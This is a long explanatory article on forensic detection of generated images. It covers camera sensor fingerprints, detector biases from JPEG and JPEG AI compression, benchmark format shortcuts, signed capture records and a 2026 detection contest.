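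Later research found several causes of the false matches. *Shedding Light on some Leaks in PRNU-based Source Attribution* (Montibeller, Asiku and colleagues, 2024) traced some of them to mislabelled devices. On the iPhone 11 Pro, most came from pictures in portrait mode. The same collection included an ordinary digital camera, the Leica Q2. Butora and Bas found that its false matches came from editing software (*The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, 2024). Adobe's programs add a repeating pattern of 128 × 128 pixels to prevent visible bands in smooth areas. When Butora and Bas removed the pattern, the false matches disappeared.

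Nisar Bhat and Bianchi (2022), in *Investigating Inconsistencies in PRNU-Based Camera Identification*, added a term to the standard model of a photograph:

I = I₀(1 + K) + θ + ε

ε is a pattern that phones of one model share but that appears in only some of their pictures. Two pictures with the pattern therefore match even if they come from different phones, while a picture without it matches neither. This explanation fit the results well for Samsung phones but less well for Huawei phones, perhaps because their different shooting modes leave different patterns.

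On some Samsung phones, the shared pattern is stronger than the sensor's own. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues avoided it on a Galaxy S10 by estimating the fingerprint from raw files, which bypass most of the processing. At the threshold of 60, the method then made no false matches for that phone and recognised 94% of the phone's own pictures. However, an examiner needs the phone itself to take raw pictures, and the cheaper models they tested can't save raw files. One of those models, the Galaxy A56 from 2025, still adds a diagonal pattern.

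In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (October 2026), Loison, Bammey and colleagues reported a correction that doesn't require raw files. They scored each picture against the fingerprint of a candidate phone, then subtracted its average score against other phones with the same model and software. A shared pattern raises all these scores, so the subtraction removes much of its effect. The table gives the percentage of pictures matched to the right phone when 5% of comparisons with wrong phones also produce a match. Ranges cover different software versions.

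| Phones | Ordinary score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8 | 60.0 |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 52.5 | 77.5 |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra | 30.0–51.7 | 44.0–70.0 |
| Apple iPhone 17 Pro Max | 11.2–32.5 | 77.5–93.8 |

The sensor's fingerprint has survived in many pictures that recent phones took without digital zoom. Keeping false matches at 5% required raising the ordinary score's threshold from 60 to values between 213 and 2,652.

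The correction makes the task easier than most real cases, because the right phone is always among the candidates. If a picture scores 300 against one phone and 250 against the only other, the corrected scores are +50 and −50. These scores show which phone is the better match, but not whether either phone took the picture. Loison and colleagues had at most six phones in each group and do not consider the method ready for forensic use.

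### Generated images tested against phone fingerprints

Many of the false matches between phones came from software, and image generators are also software. Klier and Baier (2026) therefore tested in *Boon or Bane* whether an examiner could mistake a generated image for a photograph from a particular phone. They used a 2021 collection of 550 photographs from 22 phones, including several known for false matches. They also generated images in three sizes with both OpenAI's ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4.

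They extracted each phone's fingerprint in the usual way, from the noise residuals of evenly lit pictures. For each generator and size, they did the same with three generated images. Then they compared the fingerprints with 150 other generated images and with the phones' ordinary photographs, again using the threshold of 60.

Because no light reaches a generator, earlier researchers had assumed that its noise is additive, meaning that the noise's strength does not depend on brightness. Klier and Baier measured the correlation between noise and brightness in each picture. The correlation averaged about −0.5 for both generated images and phone photographs, so both were noisier in dark areas. They conclude that there is no evidence that generated noise is mainly additive, and suggest that generators may have learned from photographs how noise varies.

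The negative correlation may arise because cameras brighten shadows, which amplifies the noise there. The result does not show that generators imitate PRNU, which is stronger in bright areas.

At first, the matching tests linked every ChatGPT test image to every phone, and Firefly images matched in 61% of comparisons. An examiner who followed the standard procedure could have attributed a generated picture to an innocent person's phone.

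Klier and Baier then looked at where the generated images matched their own generator's fingerprint, and found the peak at the last pixel in the corner. In one example, the correlation there was about ten million times as large as in the surrounding area. They repeated all the tests on the central 512 × 512 pixels, and every false match with a phone disappeared. The table gives the median scores for the generators' fingerprints.

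| Fingerprint | Test images | Whole image | Central crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly | Firefly, same size | 60,605 | 3,414 |
| Firefly | Firefly, other sizes | 32 | 23 |
| Firefly | ChatGPT | 52 | 22 |
| Firefly | Phones | 34 | 22 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT, same size | 549,325 | 85,060 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT, other sizes | 34 | 22 |
| ChatGPT | Firefly | 28 | 22 |
| ChatGPT | Phones | 36 | 22 |

The scores for unrelated crops are what chance would produce. A crop of this size can be shifted in 262,144 ways, and if the correlations follow a bell curve, the highest score among them is about 21 or 22. The false matches therefore came from the corner anomaly, whose cause is unknown, and not from a general similarity between generator noise and phone noise.

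Both generators also left a strong pattern of their own, even in the cropped images. Photographs from different cameras normally share no such pattern, so a perfect generator would leave none. The pattern depends on the size of the generated image, so an examiner with a fingerprint for only one size would miss images of other sizes. Klier and Baier caution that their dataset is small and the phones they used are outdated.

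### How detectors score phone photographs

Keuper and Keuper tried several detectors on a few dozen raw pictures from two newer iPhones. One detector, which examines an image's frequency spectrum, correctly classified as real all the iPhone 13 mini pictures taken in good light, but only half of those taken in poor light and none of the iPhone 15 Pro pictures. Wang and colleagues' 2020 detector averaged 96% on the raw pictures. The difference between good and poor light suggests that processing matters, but dark scenes also produce noisier pictures, and the sample is very small.

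In *LAION-Mobile*, a much larger test, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran 12 detectors on up to 9,115 phone photographs from the web. They set each detector's threshold for calling an image fake at the point where false alarms and misses were equally common on a reference set. UnivFD flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs as fake when the reference set used old GAN images, and 39.1% of the same photographs when it used images from a 2026 detection contest. With the contest images, the 12 detectors' rates ranged from 17% to 91%.

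These high rates are weaker evidence about phones than they seem, because the detectors may flag many other real images too. UnivFD had an AUC of only 0.600 on the contest images. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, its threshold would flag about 43% of the contest's own real images, slightly more than the share of phone photographs it flagged. Two other detectors, Effort and IAPL, flagged about 90% of the phone photographs, while the same calculation gives about 50% for the contest's real images. Phone photographs seem harder for those two than other real images.

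Von Stryk and Keuper also compared false alarms on photographs from phones that rely heavily on neural networks to process pictures and from phones that don't. Of the twelve detectors, two raised more false alarms on the heavily processed photographs, four raised fewer, and six showed no clear difference. Von Stryk and Keuper suggest that newer phones remove noise that some detectors mistake for a generator's traces. But all the phones with heavy processing dated from 2018 to 2020. They could identify only 212 of the full collection's 935,399 photographs as coming from phones released since 2021, so the results don't show how detectors treat generative zoom.

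### A matter of degree or a question of origin

Keuper and Keuper conclude that "real" can no longer mean "unaltered", since phones alter every picture with algorithms related to those in generators. They would ask instead whether an alteration changes the picture's meaning or has a harmful purpose. They admit that the answer depends on context and that a consistent definition may be impossible.

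For a detector, the boundary between real and generated photographs is a matter of degree. If a tenth of real photographs had exactly the same distribution as generated images, TV would be nine tenths of its value for the remaining photographs, so it could not exceed 0.9 however poor the generator was. Nobody has measured the actual share.

The alternative is to ask where the content came from. Von Stryk and Keuper call a picture real if a camera captured a physical scene, however the picture was processed afterwards, and fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. This definition works well for a night photograph in which software has only reduced the noise. A photograph taken at 100-times zoom meets both descriptions, because the camera captured a scene and a model synthesised part of the picture, so each part has to be judged separately.

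At the moment of capture, a phone still has the image from before the generative step, so it can record what that step changed. Masud and colleagues store a 180-kilobyte network that converts the finished picture back to the earlier image. A previous method by some of the same researchers stores a mask that marks the pixels a network may have invented. On brightened night pictures, the stored network's accuracy was 36.3 decibels, compared with 23.0 for a network with no information from the time of capture. The figures were 31.3 and 27.2 on enlarged text, and 33.0 and 32.3 on enlarged ordinary photographs.

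Even the recovered image is not purely a record of light. In the test on ordinary photographs, a network trained only for accuracy had enlarged the "authentic" version. Most colour values in any digital photograph are also estimates. It is more useful to ask whether the sensor's reading supports a particular detail. If an A and an R would have produced the same reading, the letter shown on the plate came from the model's training data. This support also comes in degrees, but it concerns what the picture is evidence of, which a detector's score does not measure.

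### What a signed capture record can prove

A signed capture record is information about a picture's origin that the camera attaches to the file, together with a digital signature. The camera computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that neither the picture nor the record has changed since. PetaPixel's *Google’s Pixel 10 Series Boosts Processing for Better Software and AI* (2025) reports that Google's Pixel 10 phones create such records themselves, using a security chip. The records follow the C2PA industry standard.

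If the key is secure, a valid signature is strong evidence that the file came from such a phone and that nobody has edited it since. Unlike PRNU, the signature does not depend on noise, so merging and denoising don't weaken it. But it covers the finished picture, including anything a network added before signing, so the misshapen jet could have a valid signature. The record shows that a generative model was involved only if the phone logs this, and it shows which parts were invented only if it includes something like a mask.

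A signature can't prove that the scene was genuine either, because someone can photograph a generated image on a screen. A missing record isn't evidence of a fake, since most existing photographs have none and a screenshot of a signed picture does not carry the original record. Masud and colleagues' stored network would need a signature too, or a forger could attach a different network that "recovers" a false original. They leave protection against such tampering to other work.

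## A benchmark in which detectors learned the file format

Most photographs are distributed as JPEG files. JPEG, a lossy format from 1992, makes files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Detectors rely largely on such detail, so compression can remove the traces they need. Compression also leaves its own traces, which in several widely used collections of test images appeared only in the real photographs.

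### How JPEG discards detail

A JPEG encoder works in four steps.

1. It converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values, and usually stores the colour values at a lower resolution.
2. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.
3. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely uniform to very fine. The transform gives 64 numbers, called coefficients, for the strength of each pattern.
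4. It divides each coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number, and packs the whole numbers into the file without further loss.

For a block with brightness values f(x, y), the coefficient for the pattern with u half-waves across and v half-waves down is

F(u, v) = ¼ c(u) c(v) Σ f(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

where the sum covers all 64 pixels, c(0) is 1/√2 and every other c is 1. The transform can be reversed, so apart from the reduced colour resolution, nearly all the loss comes from the rounding, which is called quantisation. Suppose two blocks have coefficients of 9 and 13 for the same pattern, and the step size is 10. Dividing gives 0.9 and 1.3, and both round to 1. When a program opens the file, it multiplies by the step size again and gets 10 for both blocks. Nobody can recover the difference from the file.

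Step sizes are larger for fine patterns, which people see less well, and they grow as the user lowers the quality setting, which runs from 1 to 100. Upsampling can leave a ripple in a generated image, and the step size determines whether compression removes it. If the columns of a smooth block are alternately one brightness level too light and one too dark, the ripple's largest coefficient is about 7.2. In a widely used table of step sizes, the step for that pattern is 61 at quality 50, so the coefficient rounds to 0 and the ripple disappears. At quality 90 the step is 12, so the coefficient rounds to 12 and the ripple remains, stronger than before.

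Even at quality 50, a ripple can leave a trace in blocks that aren't smooth. If the scene contributes 28 to the same coefficient, the ripple raises the total to 35.2, which rounds to 61 instead of 0. A photograph of a million pixels has more than 15,000 blocks, and a slight change in how often such coefficients round up may be enough for a detector to pick up. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that passing real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, adds unexpected energy at the highest frequencies. JPEG compression reduced this excess, but it was still clearly visible at quality 60.

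### Why shared processing cannot add a difference

As the first section noted, processing real and generated images in the same way cannot increase the total variation distance (TV) between them. This is the data-processing inequality. It holds because anyone with the original images could compress them and then apply any test that works on compressed files.

The table shows the effect on a single coefficient with a step size of 10.

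| Coefficient | Probability in real images | Probability in generated images | Value after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 13 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 |

Before compression, TV is 0.2, and the best possible accuracy is 60%. Afterwards, both sources produce 10 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2, so TV is 0 and no test can beat guessing. The generator produced 9 and 13 at the wrong rates, but both values round to 10, so the errors cancelled. In general, the probability of each output is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs that lead to it. Differences between the sources can cancel in this sum, but their total size cannot grow.

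Rounding can still widen the gap between two values. Rounded to the nearest 10, coefficients of 14 and 16 become 10 and 20, so the gap grows from 2 to 10. But if real images always had 14 and generated ones always had 16, TV was already 1 before rounding and stays at 1. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) states the inequality for a family of distances that includes TV and the KL divergence, and for random processing such as adding noise.

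The inequality limits only the best possible test, so processing can still improve a particular detector. Lu, Upenik and Ebrahimi (2021), in *Impact of Benign Modifications on Discriminative Performance of Deepfake Detectors*, ran a detector of manipulated faces on video frames processed in various ways. Its AUC was 0.714 on the unprocessed frames and 0.692 after JPEG compression at quality 50, but enlarging the frames by 30% raised it to 0.753. Enlargement added no information about which faces were fake, but it presumably gave the detector images that suited it better. A better detector could have enlarged the frames itself.

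None of this holds when the two sets are processed differently. If a generator is perfect, with a TV of 0, but only the real photographs are compressed, again with a step size of 10, every real coefficient becomes a multiple of 10. If all last digits were equally common before compression, only a tenth of the generated coefficients are multiples of 10, so a single coefficient gives a TV of at least 0.9. Ten independent coefficients would separate the two sets almost without error.

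### Real JPEGs and generated PNGs

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found that real and generated images had different file formats in GenImage, a benchmark with about 1.3 million real photographs from ImageNet and about as many images from eight generators. The photographs were JPEG files, mostly at quality 96, while the generated images were lossless PNG files. Five other collections they examined had a similar mismatch, including one that Wang and colleagues built in 2020. Its photographs were saved as PNG, but most had previously been JPEGs, and converting a file to PNG preserves its pixels exactly, including the marks of earlier compression.

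The researchers trained ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage, each on images from one generator, and then compressed the generated test images as JPEGs. Even at quality 95, which few people could distinguish from the original, the detectors started classifying most of these images as real. The detector trained on BigGAN images classified all of them as real.

That result could also mean that compression destroyed the generators' traces. So Grommelt and colleagues instead compressed real portraits, which contain no such traces and had been stored as PNG files. The table shows how often the detector trained on Midjourney images correctly classified the portraits as real.

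| Portraits | Called real (%) |
|---|---|
| PNG, as supplied | 80.45 |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100.0 |

The detector had learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph. It relied on other cues too, since it still recognised four fifths of the uncompressed portraits.

Detectors could also use image size as a clue. Each generator makes square images of a fixed size, while ImageNet photographs vary. A detector that first resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels can pick up how much each one was resized. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors did worst on real photographs close in size to the fakes they had trained on. The BigGAN detector, for example, had trained on fakes of 128 × 128 pixels and failed mainly on photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

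### Accuracy before and after the correction

To remove the difference in format, Grommelt and colleagues trained new detectors only on photographs compressed at quality 96 and compressed the generated images to the same quality. In a second experiment, they also balanced the subjects and matched the sizes, pairing photographs of 450 to 550 pixels a side with images from generators that produce 512 × 512 pixels. This cut the training data from about 320,000 images to 75,000. The table gives average accuracy over test images from all eight generators. Swin-T is a newer type of network than ResNet-50.

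| Correction in training | Detector | Test images | Original training (%) | Corrected training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | ResNet-50 | JPEG, quality 95 | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| Format | ResNet-50 | JPEG, quality 80 | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| Format | ResNet-50 | JPEG, quality 60 | 50.6 | 55.1 |
| Format and size | ResNet-50 | Standard test set | 71.7 | 82.7 |
| Format and size | Swin-T | Standard test set | 74.1 | 85.8 |

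For the last two rows, the corrected detectors received the PNG test images compressed at JPEG quality 96, so they could not use the format to identify fakes. The original detectors could use it but still did worse. Grommelt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the format clue was the same for every generator and should have helped with unfamiliar ones.

They offer two explanations. The first is that, without the shortcut, a detector has to learn traces of generation, some of which may be common to several generators. The second draws on earlier research, which found that diffusion models trained on JPEG files imitate the marks of compression. The original detectors may therefore have learned to tell genuine compression marks from one generator's imitation of them, which would help little against another generator. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

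Accuracy also fell in some cases. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 percentage points on images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size, because their earlier accuracy had come partly from recognizing that size. At quality 60, even the corrected detectors were barely better than guessing, so the mismatch was not the only reason they failed on compressed images.

The mismatch can also make compression appear to help. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested a method that measures how well an autoencoder can rebuild an image. On a sample from GenImage, the method's AUC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 when they compressed all the images at quality 50. The real images had already been through JPEG and changed less than the fakes. When they first saved all the images at quality 95, the rise halved, and almost all the rest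 came from BigGAN.

### A shortcut that moved

Grommelt and colleagues used a dataset that others had built and inferred what their detectors had learned from it. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) created the bias deliberately. They trained three copies of one detector on 800 real photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX, varying only the compression between them. Then they compressed new test images at a range of qualities and recorded how each copy's estimated probability that an image was generated changed. The table gives the average change.

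| Compression in training | Change for real photographs | Change for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random quality for both sets | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Real photographs only, quality 80 | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Generated images only, quality 80 | +0.62 | +0.25 |

The same compression therefore made one detector classify images as real and another classify them as fake. A standard robustness test measures only the loss of accuracy, so it would have given similar results for both. Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors with compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale, and found that none was completely unbiased. On one pair of datasets, compression made one of them, AIDE, slightly more accurate while shifting its scores for both real and generated images towards "real".

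In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for fake photographs in online shop reviews. Their 169,751 real photographs came from a website that had saved them as lossy WebP files, while their 16,776 generated images were JPEGs. They measured success with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.09 for guessing on this test set, where 9% of the images were generated. Their first detector scored 0.9999, but only 0.7254 after they converted the generated test images to WebP. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 after the same conversion, though these detectors were already weak on the shop photographs.

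Kuturin and colleagues first tried to fix this by converting the generated training images to WebP as well. The new detector scored 0.9976 on converted images, but it caught only 24.7% of generated images in their original format and gave them a median probability of 0.0004 of being fake. It had learned to recognise the researchers' conversion, which only the fakes had undergone.

Their second repair finished both sets the same way, by shrinking the images to 1,200 pixels and then saving them as WebP at quality 80. In repeated training runs, this raised the score on files in their original formats by 0.176 on average, and the best version reached 0.892. Its results still depended on how a file had been saved. When the researchers saved 3,000 test images in eight different ways, the label for a third of the images changed between "real" and "fake" at least once.

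Saving real and generated images the same way at the end equalises only the last step. Grommelt and colleagues point out that a photograph that was already a JPEG is then compressed twice, while a generated PNG is compressed only once. Kuturin and colleagues found that 44 simple measurements of pixel statistics could still partly separate the two sets after the shared save. They attribute this to earlier compression, though such measurements could also pick up real traces of generation.

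Researchers now usually take some precaution against detectors learning the file format. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* saved every image with the same JPEG encoder and the same step sizes. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) still used JPEG photographs and PNG fakes in its main experiments, but repeated the training with only PNG files and reported consistently high accuracy.

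### Fakes made from the photographs themselves

A more thorough remedy is to make each fake from a real photograph, so that the two share their subject, size and history. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, using 51,517 photographs and a version of Stable Diffusion designed to repaint a marked area of a picture. They marked no area, and the model regenerated the picture with the same content. They also made versions in which the model replaced one object. In some of these, they restored the original background pixels, so the detector had to find the difference in the object. They made six fakes per photograph in all, and called the resulting detector B-Free.

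They compared several ways of making the fakes, using images from seven generators and three social networks. A detector trained on fakes generated from text descriptions of the photographs averaged 61.9% accuracy. One trained on regenerated photographs averaged 81.4%, and one trained on fakes with replaced objects and further alterations averaged 96.4%. The first detector still usually scored fakes higher than real images, with an AUC of 0.935. Its accuracy was low mainly because its threshold for calling an image fake was wrong for new images.

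The next table compares B-Free with 15 published detectors. The corrected GenImage is a small version in which Guillaro and colleagues compressed the generated images about as much as the real ones.

| Test images | B-Free (%) | Best other detector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven generators and three social networks | 96.3 | 75.6 |
| GenImage, corrected | 89.3 | 79.0 |
| FakeInversion, with real images found by reverse image search | 86.2 | 96.1 |

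B-Free also uses a newer network than many of the other detectors, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of the training images from that of the network. But when Guillaro and colleagues retrained an older detector, RINE, on their images, its accuracy on the first test rose from 65.0% to 83.2%. Much of the gain therefore came from the data.

Five of the seven generators come from Synthbuster, a collection chosen because it stores real and generated images without loss. B-Free was 99.6% accurate on its Midjourney images, so real and generated images still differ when JPEG is not available as a clue, at least for generators of that age. However, Ricker and colleagues left out Synthbuster's Adobe Firefly images because they had turned out to be JPEGs saved as PNG.

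B-Free learned from one generator, and Guillaro and colleagues expect it to fail on future generators that work completely differently. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) calls this limitation "artifact bias" and adds fakes made by a second kind of network. Matching the visible content may not be enough. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) describes a later method that also matches the frequency spectra of each pair, and warns that detectors can still find shortcuts nobody has thought of.

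### Photographs compressed by a neural network

In the examples so far, detectors misinterpreted compression because of their training. JPEG AI, a newer format, causes errors even in detectors that were never trained on it. The JPEG committee, which created the original format, describes JPEG AI as the first international image standard based on end-to-end learning. The committee published the core of the standard in 2025, and ISO (2026), the international standards body, lists the file format as published in April 2026.

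A JPEG AI encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a compact array of numbers, which it rounds and packs into a file. A second network rebuilds the picture from these numbers. Like an image generator, the second network enlarges a small array into a full image, and it leaves a similar grid of bright points in the frequency spectrum.

Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, tested nine detectors on the real and generated images that the detectors' developers had used, before and after JPEG AI compression. Compression strength is measured in bits per pixel. An uncompressed colour image uses 24, and fewer bits mean stronger compression. The table gives averages over the nine detectors, calculated from the published figures.

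| Compression | Real photographs called fake (%) | Range across detectors (%) | Generated images missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 11 | 0–30 | 28 |
| JPEG AI, 1.0 bit per pixel | 28 | 0–97 | 30 |
| JPEG AI, 0.5 | 39 | 2–98 | 27 |
| JPEG AI, 0.25 | 56 | 6–99 | 20 |
| JPEG AI, 0.12 | 72 | 16–99 | 14 |
| Ordinary JPEG, quality 95 | 9 | 0–32 | 47 |
| Ordinary JPEG, quality 65 | 7 | 0–28 | 55 |

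Ordinary JPEG compression mostly makes detectors miss fakes, while strong JPEG AI compression mostly makes them call real photographs fake. Both effects were extreme in one detector, which called at least 97% of real photographs fake at every JPEG AI setting in the table and missed at least 95% of generated images after ordinary JPEG compression, even at quality 95. Without added compression, it had misclassified 13% of the real photographs and 2% of the generated images.

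The detectors seem to have learned to treat the traces of a decoding network as evidence that an image was generated, which was a sound rule when only generators used such networks. Poor picture quality does not explain the false alarms. At 0.5 bits per pixel, the compressed photographs scored 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity to the originals, yet the detectors classified 39% of them as fake.

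Cannas and colleagues retrained one of the detectors with JPEG AI versions of a fifth of its training images. Its false alarm rate fell from 78% to 41% at 0.25 bits per pixel, and from 96% to 65% at 0.12. They consider this result preliminary and think much more extensive retraining would probably be necessary.

### Evidence of rounding

In *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*, Bergmann, Brand and Riess (2025) looked for a way to distinguish JPEG AI images from generated ones. JPEG AI and image generators both use a network to produce a picture from a compact array, but only JPEG AI rounds the array first.

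Their test passes an image through the encoder of another neural compressor, which produces 320 channels of numbers. It then calculates the correlation between each channel's numbers and their rounded values. If a channel contains 0.9, 2.1 and −1.0, rounding barely changes it and the correlation is almost 1. If it contains 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, every number rounds to 0 and the correlation counts as 0. After strong JPEG AI compression, whole channels round to 0. The average correlation was 0.58 for photographs compressed to 0.12 bits per pixel, 0.81 for photographs at 0.75 bits per pixel, and 0.84 for generated images. The difference is therefore clearest under strong compression, where Cannas and colleagues found the most false alarms.

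Bergmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these correlations, using 700 photographs compressed at 0.25 bits per pixel and 700 images from the generator Stable Diffusion XL. It distinguished new images of these two kinds with 97.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 98.5% for the most strongly compressed photographs and 91.7% at 0.75 bits per pixel. The classifier also worked well on images from some generators it had not trained on, with 94.5% accuracy for Midjourney and 98.0% for ProGAN, but less well for Firefly (83.9%) and BigGAN (76.7%). For GLIDE, its accuracy was 53.8%, little better than guessing.

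Their other two cues concern a file's compression history. JPEG AI stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which makes the fine detail in the red, green and blue channels more alike. A classifier using this cue could tell compressed from uncompressed photographs with 71% to 86% accuracy, depending on the strength of compression. The third cue is that each further round of compression changes a picture less than the one before, which can reveal whether a file has been compressed with JPEG AI more than once.

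All three show what happened to a file, but not that a camera took the picture. A generated image saved with JPEG AI would have the same rounding. Bergmann and colleagues suggest using the rounding cue to adjust confidence in a detector's verdict. A "fake" verdict on an image with signs of rounding would count for less, because JPEG AI alone could have caused the verdict.

### What a generator still has to match

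If everyone sees pictures only after compression, a generator needs to match the distribution of compressed photographs, which is easier than matching the originals. If a format kept only the average brightness, any generator that matched the distribution of average brightness would be perfect. Actual formats keep much more. In *DailyBench* (2026), a test of detectors on recent generators, most detectors did worse as JPEG quality fell from 90 to 50. The strongest, FPD, was still 81.7% accurate at quality 50 on images from FLUX.2, and 73.8% on those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. If real and generated images were equally common in that test, 81.7% accuracy means that TV was at least 0.63.

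Compression marks are also part of what a generator must reproduce, because most photographs have them. The generator doesn't need to learn them, because its developer can save the output with the same encoder and settings as a camera or website, which produces real compression rounding. That removes the kind of difference GenImage's detectors relied on, but not the errors the generator made before the image was saved.

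Compression makes it harder to measure a generator's errors from detector scores. If the real and generated images were saved or compressed differently, high accuracy shows only that the two sets of files differ, as they would even if the generator were perfect. A detector may also misread the compression itself, so low accuracy on compressed files does not show that the generator's errors are gone. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of detectors misjudged 106 of 2,000 images, calling 66 real images fake and 40 fake images real. The misjudged files were more strongly compressed than the rest, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36.

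## A 2026 contest on images altered as they are online

In spring 2026, teams competed to recognise generated images that had been cropped, blurred or compressed, as pictures often are online. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest and its results. NTIRE is a workshop at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. The contest attracted 511 registrations, and 20 teams submitted valid final entries.

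### How the organisers built the test

The organisers collected 108,750 real images from the web and made 185,750 with 42 text-to-image generators released between 2022 and 2026. They wrote the prompts from descriptions of the real images so both sets would show similar subjects. They also matched the generated images to the real ones in size, shape and JPEG quality, which removed the shortcuts that detectors had learned from GenImage.

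Most of the images were for training, and the fakes among them came from 20 open-source generators. The two test sets had about 2,500 images each, roughly half of them real. Their fakes came from newer generators that were not used to make the supplied training images, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5.

The organisers left half of the test images unaltered and applied one to five random alterations to each of the others. The whole contest used 36 kinds of alteration, including simple ones such as blur and noise, as well as JPEG AI compression, invisible watermarks and attacks designed to erase watermarks.

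Real and generated images went through the same alterations, but the real images had already been online, where websites had probably resized or compressed some of them, while the generated ones were new. Matching the final JPEG quality does not remove this difference, which may explain some of the detectors' success.

### Scores on untouched and altered images

The table gives AUC averaged over the two test sets. Only the score on altered images counted for the ranking.

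| Rank and team | Untouched images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. MICV | 0.9974 | 0.9723 |
| 2. Ant International | 0.9972 | 0.9721 |
| 3. TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.9786 | 0.9251 |
| 9. Shallow Real | 0.9953 | 0.8336 |

In random pairs of one real and one generated image, MICV's detector rates the real one as more likely to be generated about once in 380 pairs when the images are untouched, and once in 36 when they are altered. Each test had only about 1,250 altered images, so the gap between the first two teams is far too small to show which detector is better. Shallow Real nearly matched them on untouched images but came ninth, so a good score on those is weak evidence that a detector will do well on altered ones.

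The formula linking AUC to TV shows that, given these scores, the TV between real and generated images was at least about 0.93 for the untouched images and 0.76 for the altered ones.

Those bounds cover ten generators together, and one might have been much better than the rest. If one generator was perfect and produced a tenth of the fakes, any detector would rank its images above real ones only half the time, so the detector's AUC over all the fakes could not exceed 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. MICV scored 0.974 and 0.971 on the two sets of altered images, and higher on the unaltered ones. If the generators had roughly equal shares of the fakes, and the difference in file history did not matter much, none of them was perfect.

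The contest tested detectors from early 2026 against generators from the same period, and it does not show that a perfect generator is impossible. Nobody retrained the generators against the winning detectors, and results from a fixed set of generators cannot set a lower limit on the errors of future ones.

### What the best entries had in common

The leading teams retrained very large encoders, which other researchers had trained on general images, to separate real images from fakes. Most combined several networks. MICV averaged the outputs of two groups, one with four encoders and one with two. Ant International used two networks with 7 billion parameters each, which together process about two images a second on a powerful graphics processor.

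Both teams also added training data, about a million images for Ant International and millions for MICV. MICV's data included images from Nano Banana Pro and the Seedream and GPT-Image families, all of which were also represented in the tests. MICV's score therefore does not show how well its detector would detect images from a completely unfamiliar generator.

The teams altered their training images heavily too, often with several alterations in a row. The third-placed team trained on each image together with an altered copy. *Boosting Robust AIGI Detection with LoRA-based Pairwise Training* (2026), which describes this entry, says the team wanted the detector to rely on high-level features of the picture because fine detail is too fragile. After inspecting the validation images, the team also added three kinds of alteration that seemed to match them better. This is legitimate in a contest,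 but in ordinary use no one can inspect the images beforehand. Gushchin and colleagues later built the REALIS dataset and kept several groups of alterations, including neural compression and watermarking, out of detector training so that the test would contain unfamiliar ones.

The results don't show which of these choices mattered most, because the teams differed in all of them at once.

### Which generators and alterations are hardest

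The contest's results table has one score per team for each set of images, so it does not show which generators or alterations caused the most errors, though other studies from 2026 give some indication.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, collected 126,600 images from 26 recent generators and as many real ones, and saved them all as JPEGs. They tested 15 published detectors as released, and most were close to 50% accurate. Retraining on 5% of the collection greatly improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues' 2020 detector rose from 52.8% to 84.8%, and a new detector by Ding and colleagues reached 88.5%. The new generators' images therefore still contained detectable traces, and the old detectors had failed largely because their training images were out of date. But the new detector's accuracy fell to about 69% on two other collections of recent images.

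Ding and colleagues scored their detector on each generator's images by average precision, which is 100% for a perfect detector and about 50% for guessing when half the images are fake. The hardest generators to detect were ERNIE-Image (83.5%) and SANA-1.5 (83.9%), and the easiest was OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 (99.9%). Difficulty depends partly on the detector, since another detector did better on SANA-1.5. The GPT-Image-1.5 pictures also came from an existing benchmark with its own prompts, which may have made them easier to recognise.

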